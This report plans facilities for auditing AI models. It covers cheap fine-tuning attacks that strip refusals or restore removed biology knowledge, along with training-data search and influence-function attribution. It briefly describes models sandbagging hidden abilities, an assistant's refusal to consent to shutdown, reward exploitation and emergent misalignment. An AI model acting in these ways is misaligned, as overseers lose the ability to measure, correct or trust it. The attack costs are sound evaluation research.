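Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 such models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them hardened against tampering. Eight of the attacks change the weights and one alters activations. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, and the researchers scored how fully the model then complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under its strongest attack. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93 after training on 64 examples.

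The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, the search picked attacks that badly damaged some models. Qwen3 8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged may agree to help but be unable to help much. A facility therefore needs to run general capability tests after every attack.

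It also needs time for many runs. Forty settings for each of eight weight-changing attacks make 320 training runs per model.

Defences against fine-tuning attacks tend to do worse in outside tests than in their designers' own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that research on defences often reports resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack defences added after pretraining, the best last only several hundred training steps.

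### Does removed knowledge come back?

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of dual-use biology from Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions per method and added one public model, then tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each of the 65 models.

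The original model answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, where guessing would score 25%. The version that best combined unlearning with general ability scored 26%. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack to 66%. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers added more than 25 points. One step can't teach a model much biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

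These results also matter for closed models, because a thief might fine-tune stolen weights or a customer might misuse a fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning also gives a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks could achieve. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the strongest prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. If fine-tuning fails to recover some knowledge, a prompt will probably fail too. However, the evidence comes from variants of a single small model, and attack results on the main question set poorly predicted results on the institute's own biology test.

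Fine-tuning a model to provide dangerous knowledge is harder if the model never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed over 8% of documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. But they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. Adding a defence after pretraining prevented this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

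Even strong resistance can be cheap to overcome. The four fine-tuning attacks in that study took about 17 hours on two H200s. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full fine-tuning run costs about $50 and that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. They also filtered viral proteins out of the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

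In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by periodically training their models, during pretraining, to get worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for a dangerous subject. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The ratio was only three for a 113-million-parameter model, so the method may work better at larger sizes. Even so, one H100 could train on 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute at the speed assumed earlier.

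Filtering alone resisted fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model and on 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of test. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues used factual questions. The models also differed in size and training. A contract that requires resistance to a given number of fine-tuning tokens should therefore name the test and the target score.

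### What can a model do at its best?

The most ambitious published test of this kind is OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without loss of general ability. They then trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises with a terminal.

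Measuring the model's abilities required removing its refusals. The released model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while the trained version outscored the human experts. Overall, the trained versions still fell short of o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High capability. The result contributed to the decision to release the model.

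Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open-weight models no comparable training, so the study probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Its estimate of how dangerous gpt-oss could become also relies on one company's methods in 2025, and better methods could raise that estimate. Such tests are rare, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before publication.

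A model may also hide an ability it already has. The sandbagging game showed that training it on a few correct answers can bring the ability out. This takes far less training than teaching a new skill.

### Memory for full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Most researchers use the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient squared:

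m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η · m / (√v + δ)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, η is the step size and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (A small correction applies in the first steps.) The averages smooth out noisy gradients and give each weight its own effective step size, but the GPUs have to store them throughout training. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the usual total, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises it per parameter:

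- 2 bytes for the weight at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register at 16 bits
- 8 bytes for m and v at 32 bits

That makes 16 bytes. The 12-byte figure used earlier for lenses and sparse autoencoders leaves out the 32-bit copy. For a model with N parameters,

memory for full fine-tuning = 16 × N + activations and working space

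A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 16 TB of memory, which takes at least 114 H200 GPUs at 141 GB each, before counting activations. The table rounds up to whole eight-GPU nodes and compares that number of nodes with the number needed just to run the same model at 16 bits.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bytes each | Minimum H200s | Minimum nodes | Nodes to run it at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
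| 744 billion | 11.9 TB | 85 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 114 | 15 | 2 |
| 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB | 318 | 40 | 6 |
| 5 trillion | 80 TB | 568 | 71 | 10 |

In practice these minimums are too low because they leave too little memory for activations. A 1-trillion-parameter model on 15 nodes has less than 8 GB per GPU left for activations, and a model the size of Kimi K3 on 40 nodes has only 1 GB per GPU.

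*M+Adam* (2026) lists lower-memory variants of Adam that need 8 to 10 bytes per parameter, mainly because they store m and v at 16 bits. At 8 bytes, the 1-trillion-parameter model would need at least 57 H200s. An evaluator who used one of these variants would need to show that the lower precision had not weakened the attack.

### What LoRA saves

Beside each fixed weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B:

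W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant. If W has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, B has d₁ rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d₂ columns. The number r is the rank, and the pair has r × (d₁ + d₂) parameters. One weight grid in a Kimi K3 expert has 3,584 × 3,072 weights, about 11 million. At rank 16 its added matrices have about 106,000, or 1% as many.

Only the added parameters, known together as an adapter, need gradients and optimiser averages:

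memory for LoRA = (bytes per weight × N) + (16 × adapter parameters) + activations and working space

The second term can still be large in a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K3 has 247,296 expert grids, so an adapter of rank 16 on each would have 26 billion parameters and take 421 GB. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, divided the rank by the number of experts active for each token. By that rule, a total rank of 16 becomes rank 1 in each Kimi K3 expert, and the adapter would have 1.6 billion parameters and take 26 GB. Either adapter would fit beside the 4-bit weights on two nodes, though the larger one would use more than half of the remaining memory.

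Two nodes are enough only if the training software can work with 4-bit weights. Such software now exists for at least two very large models. LMSYS (2026), which develops open-source software for serving models, reported a 12-hour LoRA run on the published 4-bit version of Kimi K3 in which the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Getting such a run to work can take considerable engineering. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes a similar project in which the 4-bit model at first did not fit in the available memory.

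LoRA also lets researchers who have trained different versions of a model share one running copy, because that copy can serve many adapters at once. Saving the results takes less storage too. All 320 runs of a TamperBench-style search on Kimi K3 at 16 bits would take about 1,800 TB with full fine-tuning and about 1 TB with the smaller adapter.

### Memory sets the size, until reinforcement learning

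Training takes six operations per active parameter per token: two for the forward pass, two to carry gradients back through the layers, and two to compute gradients for the weights. LoRA mostly skips the last two. This is consistent with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results, which says LoRA takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

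Suppose researchers fully fine-tune a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on a billion tokens, more than three times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks.

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

The job takes roughly 130 H200-hours at the speed assumed earlier, about 40% of a GPU's peak. Holding the data structures used in training requires 114 GPUs, which would finish the job in 70 minutes. Eight GPUs could do it in 17 hours if they had enough memory.

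Large mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently because the GPUs have to exchange tokens whenever the router picks experts on other GPUs, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains. At 10% of peak, the job would take about 530 H200-hours, but the 114 GPUs would still finish it in under five hours.

Reinforcement learning takes much more computation. The researchers cannot simply show the model the right answer, because they may not have one. Each round has four steps:

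1. Give the model a task, such as a hacking exercise, and let it make several attempts.
2. Score each attempt.
3. Subtract the average score for that task, so that better-than-average attempts count as positive.
4. Adjust the weights to make the positive attempts more likely and the others less likely.

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts is slow because the model has to write its own training text one token at a time and may need to wait for a browser or terminal to respond. Each attempt also teaches the model little. Thinking Machines estimates that an attempt thousands of tokens long supplies about one bit of information if it is scored only as a success or failure. Supervised training supplies about a thousand times as much because the model learns from every token.

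A modest run might have 200 rounds of 256 tasks, with eight attempts of 8,000 tokens at each task, for a total of 3.3 billion tokens. Generating and training on these tokens would take about 580 H200-hours for the model above at 40% of peak speed, and generation usually runs well below that speed. At a much smaller scale, *PEFT-Arena* (2026) reports about 200 GPU-hours for a 200-step reinforcement learning run, compared with about 100 for supervised LoRA training of a 7-billion-parameter model, including evaluation.

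Full reinforcement learning also needs more memory. A 1-trillion-parameter model needs the 16 TB for training and usually another 2 TB for a copy that generates the attempts. Many methods also compare the model with its original version, which adds 2 TB and brings the total to 20 TB, or at least 142 H200s. LoRA can avoid most of this, since switching off the adapter gives back the original model. BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory*, a secondary account, describes LoRA reinforcement learning on the 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with 64 H800s. These GPUs have about 5 TB of memory in total, less than a third of what full fine-tuning would need.

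Failed runs add to the compute and time required. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learning method caused the router in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to concentrate on too few experts, while another method kept its choices more varied. Facilities need to schedule time to find out which method works on an unfamiliar model.

For the most demanding tests, computation can limit a facility more than memory does. The low end of Wallace and colleagues' budget range, $1 million, buys 200,000 H200-hours at $5 each. A facility with 114 H200s would need 73 days to supply them. One with four nodes would need almost nine months, even if the model fitted easily in memory.

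### When LoRA is an adequate test

LoRA is a good test when the attack requires the model to learn little. In TamperBench, the average compliance score after harmful training was 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. LoRA is probably also a good test for hidden abilities, because the model already has them.

LoRA also works well for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems with rank-1 adapters. Its run made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which provides about 320,000 bits of information at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that.

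LoRA may understate what an attacker could do when restoring a large body of missing knowledge, because that task resembles pretraining. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises experiments on Llama 2 7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for learning to follow instructions but not for continued pretraining. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), however, found that higher-rank adapters matched or slightly beat full training at absorbing new facts on a 1-billion-parameter model.

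A higher rank may not solve the problem. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) found that standard adapters use far less capacity than their rank allows. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weights with very different structure, so equal scores on one test don't guarantee equal behaviour on another.

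LoRA may work better on larger models. Even the smaller Kimi K3 adapter has five times as many parameters as there were tokens in the training text for O'Brien and colleagues' attack, so it might be able to store everything in that text. But this is a guess based on much smaller models, and resting a safety claim on it would be risky.

Bad settings can make LoRA look weaker than it is. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, tolerates large batches less well, and performs much worse if the adapters cover only the attention layers. Leaving adapters off the experts in a mixture-of-experts model saves memory but probably weakens the attack, because the adapters again cover only part of the model.

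An evaluator can reasonably start with LoRA. If the attack succeeds, the safeguard has failed and full fine-tuning is unnecessary. If the attack fails, and the developer's claim depends on the knowledge being absent from the model, the evaluator should ask for a full fine-tuning run.

### What a developer's service can replace

Many of these tests could run through a fine-tuning service on the developer's own servers. The attacks in Che and colleagues' study used at most 400 examples and 50 steps, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated several through commercial fine-tuning services. A service suits tests of refusals and sandbagging if the evaluator can choose the examples and question the trained model without limits.

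Ordinary commercial access would not be enough for these tests, because developers screen training data for harmful content and may block the evaluator's examples. Hossain and colleagues point out that an attacker can disguise harmful data to get past such screens. The developer should therefore switch off the screening for evaluators and test it separately.

The evaluator also needs control over the attack protocol. An evaluator can't test whether a model resists full fine-tuning through a service that offers only LoRA at a fixed learning rate, or use reinforcement learning or a custom loss through one that accepts only example answers. The evaluator may also need access to the trained model's activations. A more flexible service could offer each of these, but the developer would have to build them.

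Two limitations are harder to remove. The developer can see any data the evaluator uploads, which may rule out classified or otherwise sensitive test material, and the evaluator has to trust that the service trained the right model as requested. An isolated facility avoids the first problem if the evaluators control its machines and logs. It reduces the second because they can run the training themselves.

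Outsiders may still need the developer's help to find out what a model can do at its best. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning software and datasets for gpt-oss, and outsiders starting from public tools would probably get less out of the model. For this test, the access agreement should cover the developer's training code, its recommended settings and some of its engineers' time.

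## Analysing the training data

Probes and fine-tuning attacks can show how a model behaves, but the reason for the behaviour is often in its training data. For example, researchers could not explain why Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers in Russian until they found half-translated examples in its training data. Access to the data was also one of the differences between the teams in the hidden-objective auditing game.

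Research on training data involves four main tasks, each of which needs different files.

| Task | Question | What the facility must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Did this passage appear in training? | Raw text or token files, with an index |
| Contamination check | Did test questions leak into the data? | The same index, plus the test questions |
| Attribution | Which examples caused this behaviour? | The examples as the model saw them, and the weights; for reinforcement learning, also the prompts, attempts and rewards |
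| Checkpoint comparison | When did this behaviour appear? | Saved versions of the model, and a record of the order of the data |

Token files contain text that the developer has converted to token numbers. They record exactly what the model was trained on, but the raw text is more likely to include details such as each page's web address.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Frontier developers rarely publish how much text they use, so we use 30 trillion tokens as a planning figure. At four bytes per token, the token files fill 120 TB. Reading them all at 1 GB per second would take 33 hours for every search, so the facility needs an index.

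*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For example, number the words of "the cat saw the dog" from 1 to 5. Sorted alphabetically, the sentence's five possible endings start at word 2 ("cat saw the dog"), word 5 ("dog"), word 3 ("saw the dog"), word 1 ("the cat saw the dog") and word 4 ("the dog"), so the suffix array is 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. The two endings that start with "the" are next to each other. In a text of any length, all the endings that start with a given phrase form a single block in the same way, so the software can count the phrase by finding the first and last entries in its block. To find each one, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain that entry, and repeats. This takes about 38 steps for a list of 275 billion entries.

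Infini-gram counted a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average, using an index of 1.4 trillion tokens. The index stays on disk and needs no GPU. Building it took about two days on one server with 128 CPUs. At that rate, indexing 30 trillion tokens would take about 43 days on one server, or a little over four days on ten.

The infini-gram index takes seven bytes per token, which would be 210 TB for 30 trillion tokens. This figure already includes the text. Two of the seven bytes store the token and the other five store its entry in the suffix array. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, though, and many current models have larger vocabularies. A facility then has two options:

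- It can keep the model's own tokens at four bytes each and add five-byte entries, for a total of 270 TB. A five-byte entry can point to only about 275 billion four-byte tokens, so the index would have to be split into about 110 pieces, or shards.
- It can convert the text to a smaller vocabulary for searching, which takes about 210 TB, and keep the original token files separately, for a total of about 330 TB.

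A compressed index is much smaller. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and works out the others when a search needs them. It also rearranges the text into a form that compresses well and from which the software can reconstruct the original. The index is 44% of the size of the original text and needs no separate copy of it. At roughly four bytes of text per token, an index of 30 trillion tokens would take up about 53 TB.

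Searches of the compressed index are slower. Counting a 1,000-character string took between 8 and 25 seconds, depending on the collection. Indexing 46 TB of text took 50 days on one server, so 120 TB would take about 130 days, although the work is easy to split among servers. The compressed index is adequate for occasional searches, but a team that wants to trace whole answers should pay for the larger one.

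### Tracing a whole answer

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, extended infini-gram to compare a model's answers with its training data. They worked with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data. Their system has four main steps:

1. For each token in the answer, find the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the training data.
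2. Keep the passages that are least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and answer.

The first step needs only one search per token, for the text from that token to the end of the answer. That full text usually appears nowhere in the data, but the search ends where it would have been in the alphabetical list. One of the two entries next to that position begins with the longest match for the start of the text that exists in the data.

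OLMoTrace searched 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer, using a server with 64 virtual CPUs, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of solid-state disk. Disk reads limit the speed, because each token in the answer requires about 960 small reads across 12 shards. With 110 shards, each token would require about 8,400 reads, and an answer of average length would take around 50 seconds on the same disks. A specification should therefore state how many random reads per second the disks can handle, as well as their capacity.

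In one case, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem and the system found a step of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out that a match like this does not prove that the training document caused the answer.

Exact search also misses slightly altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable interrupts the match.

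### Checking for leaked test questions

Contamination checks use the same index. Xu and colleagues took every 50-character string in a test question, starting at each word in turn, and calculated the share that appeared in the data:

η = (strings found at least once) / (all strings)

They called a question clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or more, and suspicious in between. Of 24 widely used tests, 12 had more than trivial contamination in at least one of the collections they searched. Up to 40% of the entries in SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty. Most of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

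Checking a thousand questions this way, with 30 strings each, requires 30,000 searches, which would take ten minutes at infini-gram's measured speed.

Test questions that leak into the training data can inflate a model's scores on capability tests. In alignment tests, they may also help the model recognise that it is being tested, so evaluators should search the data for published descriptions of a scenario as well as its exact text.

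A low η is weaker evidence than a high one, because exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Searching by meaning would catch some of these, but it requires a vector for every passage. With 512-token passages and 768 two-byte numbers per vector, the vectors for 30 trillion tokens would take about 90 TB.

### Influence functions

Text search finds examples that resemble an answer, but a model may have learned a behaviour from examples that share no words with it. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if its training data had included one more copy of a given example. The formula is

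I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, z is a training example and L is the model's loss on that example. The function f measures the behaviour under study, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives showing how the gradient for each weight changes as each weight changes.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Training on z would move the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient ∇L(z, θ). H⁻¹ then shrinks the movement in directions where the loss on the rest of the data would rise steeply. The last multiplication gives the effect of this movement on f.

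Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a large model, because H is too big: with 52 billion weights, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The exact inverse also may not exist. The formula assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, but in practice developers stop training earlier, and many sets of weights would fit the data equally well.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. It describes the layer's part of H with two much smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, plus a correction for each weight. For one weight grid in a Kimi K3 expert, the exact table would have 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries. EK-FAC needs about 33 million, which is still three times the number of weights in the grid. For all of Kimi K3's routed experts, it needs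 about 8 trillion numbers, so using EK-FAC on a model of that size would require further compression.

The approximation estimates what would happen if the model learned a little more from z while staying close to its current weights and outputs. This can differ from the result of retraining the model from scratch.

### What large searches cost and found

Even with a fast approximation of H⁻¹, the software has to compute a gradient for every training example it considers. Grosse and colleagues note that searching a model's entire pretraining data would take as much compute as pretraining it. For a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the search would take about 13 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or 23 years in a facility with 64 GPUs.

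Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens in total. They compressed the gradients of their queries so that they could test many queries in one pass. They also tried using shared keywords to pick 10,000 sequences per query, which takes less compute but tends to miss more abstract connections.

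One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence came from a science fiction story in which a computer called Hal is reluctant to part from its crew. The researchers concluded that such role-playing mostly imitates examples in the data. They also found that influence was spread over many sequences, so removing a few would probably not remove a behaviour. But they studied pretrained models, while the refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned model.

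*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched all the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, which was 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Its method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each passage to 65,536 numbers and saves it so later queries can reuse it. The saved gradients took 87 TB. At the same rate, 30 trillion tokens would take about 16,000 TB, and a larger model might need less compression to get good results.

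The most influential passages often did not state the relevant fact. BM25, a keyword-ranking formula, was about twice as good as the attribution method TrackStar at finding passages that supported a fact. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer over 2.5 times as much as BM25's did. Text search is therefore the better way to check whether the data contained some information, while attribution is better for finding what changed the model.

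### How far to trust attribution

The best test of an attribution method is to remove training examples, retrain the model and check whether the method correctly predicted the effect. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, by retraining GPT-2 on 400 different selections of fine-tuning data.

| Method | What it needs | Correlation with actual results |
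|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, replayed from saved states | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through every training step, so outsiders can normally use it only on fine-tuning they have run themselves. The two methods that can handle pretraining data are the least accurate of the methods covered here.

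In their paper on *dattri-LLM*, a competing library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that another method that follows the training run slightly outperformed MAGIC on GPT-2 and took less time. They also ran three simpler methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200s. That test covered only 512 sequences, so it shows that the methods fit in memory but not that a large search would be practical.

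The top-ranked examples may also lack the property that the investigator cares about. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. They checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the property. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and results may be better for larger ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), no attribution method in one benchmark was best at every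 task.

Despite these weaknesses, attribution has produced useful results on fine-tuning data. Quirke and colleagues took a model that had learned little about biological threats, fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens that included the missing subject, and used MAGIC to rank the tokens. Removing the top 10% and retraining raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

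They also describe a project on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers had a language model score the misbehaviour in a set of answers, then traced the high-scoring answers back to training examples. Removing those examples reduced the misalignment at least as much as removing the ones flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text.

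Researchers in a facility should treat attribution scores as leads. They can confirm a lead by removing the high-scoring examples and retraining, which is practical for LoRA fine-tuning but infeasible for pretraining.

### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. Researchers can run the same test on several checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared, then search only the data the model saw in that interval. If a behaviour persists once the model has learned it, six tests are enough to find the first of 64 checkpoints that shows it. This search requires a record of the order in which the model saw the data, and the access agreement should name that record.

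For a model the size of Kimi K3, the 16-bit weights of 20 checkpoints take 112 TB. To resume training exactly, a researcher needs the full state (the 32-bit weights and the optimiser's averages), which takes about 34 TB per checkpoint, or 670 TB for 20.

Full states are rarely worth this much space. Comparing the behaviour of checkpoints requires only their weights, and the facility doesn't need to store even those if the developer lets evaluators query old checkpoints. Comparing internals, for instance with a crosscoder, requires the weights on site. For many safety questions, three versions are enough, taking 17 TB in total: the model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

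MAGIC needs many full states. The version that avoids extra computation stores roughly √N of them for a run of N training steps, so a 10,000-step run needs about 100. Those states would take up 3,400 TB for full fine-tuning of Kimi K3, but only 2 TB for the smaller LoRA adapter described earlier.

### When post-training data is enough

Post-training, the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, uses far less data than pretraining. OLMo 2 32B, the largest model that OLMoTrace covers, had 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data, about 1/2,900 of the total. The table compares those 1.6 billion tokens with 30 trillion.

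| Requirement | 30 trillion tokens | 1.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token files | 120 TB | 6 GB |
| Token files with a suffix array | 270 TB | 14 GB |
| Saved gradients in TrackStar's format | 16,000 TB | 0.4 TB |
| Computing each example's gradient once, for a model like Kimi K3 | 13 million GPU-hours | 690 GPU-hours |

Frontier developers probably use much more post-training data than this, but even a thousand times as much would need only 14 TB for text search.

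Post-training data is the natural place to look for the source of flattery, refusals, reward exploitation or an objective that someone trained into the model. Reward records are especially useful for studying reward exploitation, because researchers can search them for attempts that scored well without completing the task. The records should include every attempt, its score, and the code or model that assigned the score. The modest reinforcement learning run in the previous section would produce about 13 GB of attempts.

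Researchers usually need the pretraining data to study a model's dangerous knowledge, because the model learns most of its facts there. They usually need it to check for contamination too, because test questions often leak through ordinary web pages. Searching only the post-training data can prove a leak but can't rule one out.

### Bringing the data in or sending queries out

The volume of text data is manageable. The 120 TB of token files would fit on a few large drives, and the facility could copy them in under two days. Images and video would take far more space.

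The legal and commercial obstacles are harder to overcome. Training data can contain personal information from the web and from users' conversations, and a search tool makes that information easier to find. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn of this risk with OLMoTrace, and of similar risks with copyrighted and toxic text. A developer's licence for a publisher's archive may forbid sharing copies with anyone else. Developers also treat which data they use and in what proportions as a trade secret. Supplying an index instead of the text solves none of these problems, because anyone who has the index can reconstruct the text.

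Hurel and colleagues include the full training data in AL3, unlike Charnock and colleagues, so a contract for "AL3 access" should specify which definition applies.

The alternative is to leave the data with the developer. Researchers would write a query inside the facility, have it approved for release, and send it to the developer, which would run the search and return the results. This works well for text searches and contamination checks, because researchers can often specify them in advance and may need only counts in return. It is slow for exploratory work, in which each search depends on the results of the last.

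Queries also reveal the auditors' suspicions to the developer, and a contamination check could expose secret test questions. Auditors can reduce this risk by mixing real queries with decoys. They also have to trust that the developer searched all the data. They can partly check this by getting the model to recite some long, distinctive passages and including those among the queries. If the search fails to find text that the model evidently memorised, the index is probably incomplete.

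Brundage and colleagues suggest two further options for information that is too sensitive to hand over. A few members of the audit team could view it on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary. Either could help when auditors need more than a count but cannot be given the full documents, though an AI summary may omit something an auditor would have noticed.

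A mixed arrangement suits most facilities. The developer would bring in the post-training data, the reward records and the three main checkpoints, perhaps 20 to 40 TB in total. It would keep the pretraining data on its own systems, build a suffix-array index of it, and agree to answer approved queries within a fixed time, such as one working day. A facility that expects to audit for dangerous knowledge should also negotiate for an on-site compressed index of the pretraining data, which would take about 53 TB. No facility of the size considered here could run attribution over the full pretraining data, and only the developer could realistically attempt it.

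## Building a software stack without an internet connection

Most software for probing, training and searching is designed to run with an internet connection. Installers fetch packages, and many programs fetch more files when they start. According to vLLM's *Supported Models*, vLLM downloads models by default from Hugging Face, a public model library. Staff at an isolated facility have to carry in all these files, and they may not notice that one is missing until a researcher tries the feature that needs it.

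### How each layer gets in

Most of the stack arrives in containers or through a package mirror. A container bundles a program with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on every machine. A package mirror is an internal copy of the packages that the facility has approved from a public library.

| Layer | Purpose | Route in |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and GPU driver | Let programs use the hardware | Signed files from the vendors, changed rarely |
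| CUDA (Nvidia's computing software), PyTorch and vLLM | Run the model | One signed container |
| Interpretability, training and evaluation libraries | Run the experiments | Package mirror |
| Notebooks and editors | Let researchers write and run code | Container or package mirror |
| Open-weight models and documentation | Provide stand-ins, assistants and reference material | One copy on shared storage |
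| Researchers' own code | Defines the experiments | Code review |

The GPU driver version limits which containers will run. NRP's *Managing AI Models*, a guide for users of a shared research computing network, lists driver 570 as the minimum for CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, and driver 580 for CUDA 13.0. Changing the driver affects every container on the machine, so staff should install one recent enough for the containers they expect to import over the next year.

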